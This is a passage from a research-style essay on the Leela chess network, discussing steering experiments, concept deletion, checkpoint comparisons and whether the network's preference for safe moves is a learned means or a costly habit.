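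A steering direction might also work by promoting a type of move without affecting the network's view of safety. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that made these moves more likely would help. Concepts that separated such moves from others more clearly did tend to be better for steering, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.37. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. The fourth, the safety of the network's own king, was only slightly above the prediction.

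The objection that puzzles reward aggression is harder to answer. In the general set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Making a network more aggressive could raise its score on such puzzles even if it did not favor safety too much. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

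Steering at an early layer partly addresses this objection. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at the third layer, the intermediate policies on the recovered puzzles hardly changed. About three quarters of the gain for the winning move came in the final layer, where the network normally rejects it. A better test would use attacking and defensive puzzles of equal difficulty. If the network missed winning attacks much more often than winning defensive moves, the case that it is too cautious would be considerably stronger.

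Removing a concept from the training data also removes whatever else the deleted positions contain. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge this problem, but even their largest deletion took out less than 14% of the data. The network trained without the dark-squared pawns serves as a control, and its tiny loss suggests that missing data does little harm by itself. However, the margins in the table seem to cover only random variation in game results. Two networks trained on identical data could also differ by several points, so repeated training runs are needed to check whether the smaller losses are real.

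Researchers can instead delete a concept from the activations of a finished network, which avoids retraining. Pálsson and Björnsson describe earlier studies of language models in which later layers recovered some of the deleted information, and others in which the deletion left part of the concept in place and damaged unrelated features. The network's moves may therefore stay the same because the concept survived, or change because other features were damaged. A deletion should count as evidence of a priority only if it changes the network's choices in the conflict positions but not in the partner positions.

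### From layers to checkpoints

The Leela study compares the layers of one trained network, not checkpoints from its training. A middle layer is not an earlier version of the network, because all the layers learned together and the policies read from the middle ones never generated any training games. The other Leela networks with forgotten puzzles came from different training generations, but the researchers compared layers there too. Their results therefore don't show that Leela became more cautious during training.

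To test whether a trend reflects a learned priority, a researcher would compare the final policies of successive checkpoints. They would first calculate each checkpoint's expected concept change on the same 10,000 positions and fit the choice model. If these show a shift towards safety, they would then collect puzzles that an early checkpoint solves and a late one fails. The early checkpoint will solve some by luck, so it makes sense to keep only puzzles that several neighbouring checkpoints also solve.

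The researcher then steers the late checkpoint away from safety, choosing the layer and strength on half of the puzzles and testing on the other half. The steering direction has to come from the late checkpoint, because a direction from the early one may no longer represent the same concept. If this recovers many more of the lost solutions than steering in random directions does, increased caution is a likely cause of the loss. Steering the early checkpoint towards safety should make it fail the puzzles that the late checkpoint fails.

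The same steps would work for attacks on the queen. If a rise in attacks reflects a priority, steering the late checkpoint against such attacks should bring its choices in the conflict positions closer to those of the early checkpoint. The steering should have much less effect where the attack is clearly the best move.

### Useful means or costly habit

A network may favour safe moves because they win more games, in which case safety is a means to winning. If the network keeps choosing safe moves in positions where they lose the game, safety has become a habit. The training procedure can help to distinguish the two because the reward depends only on the game's result.

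On the forgotten puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's training target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, while the network's policy typically gave that move only about 16%. So further training would have corrected the network's preference for safety in these positions.

The same preference may well be useful in ordinary games. The network's final policy is rated 2268, while the policy from the second-to-last layer is rated only 1670. So the final layer makes the network far stronger overall, even though it steers the network away from many winning sacrifices. The rating gap doesn't measure the value of caution, because the final layer does much more than add caution.

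The habit does less harm when the engine searches. The table compares how often the engine finds the first move of a forgotten puzzle when its search uses the final policy and when it uses the policy from the second-to-last layer. The search limit is the number of positions the engine may examine.

| Search limit | Final policy | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
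| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the top row is there by definition. With 800 positions, the two policies are almost equal. A habit that loses games when the network plays without search may therefore do little more than waste time when the program uses search.

A researcher can test each checkpoint for a habit of playing safe by varying how much expected score the safe move gives up. In an invented example, a checkpoint chooses the safe move in 60% of positions where it is as good as the alternative. If this falls to 5% when the safe move's expected score is 20 points lower than the alternative's, the checkpoint treats safety as a means to a higher score. If it falls only to 50%, the preference for safe moves hardly depends on the score lost.

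The checkpoint might also keep choosing the safe move because it doesn't see what it gives up by doing so. The forgotten puzzles show how hard this is to rule out. In these puzzles, Leela's average estimated chance of winning before the winning move is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the move, it is 75.6%. The network recognises most of these wins after the winning move has been played, but apparently not when it has to choose the move.

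The researcher can also make two copies of a late checkpoint and continue training both by self-play, starting some of one copy's games from positions where the safe move lowers the chance of winning. If that copy soon stops choosing safe moves in new positions like these, but still favours them where they don't lower the chance of winning, its earlier choices probably came from a habit that there had been no opportunity to correct in training.
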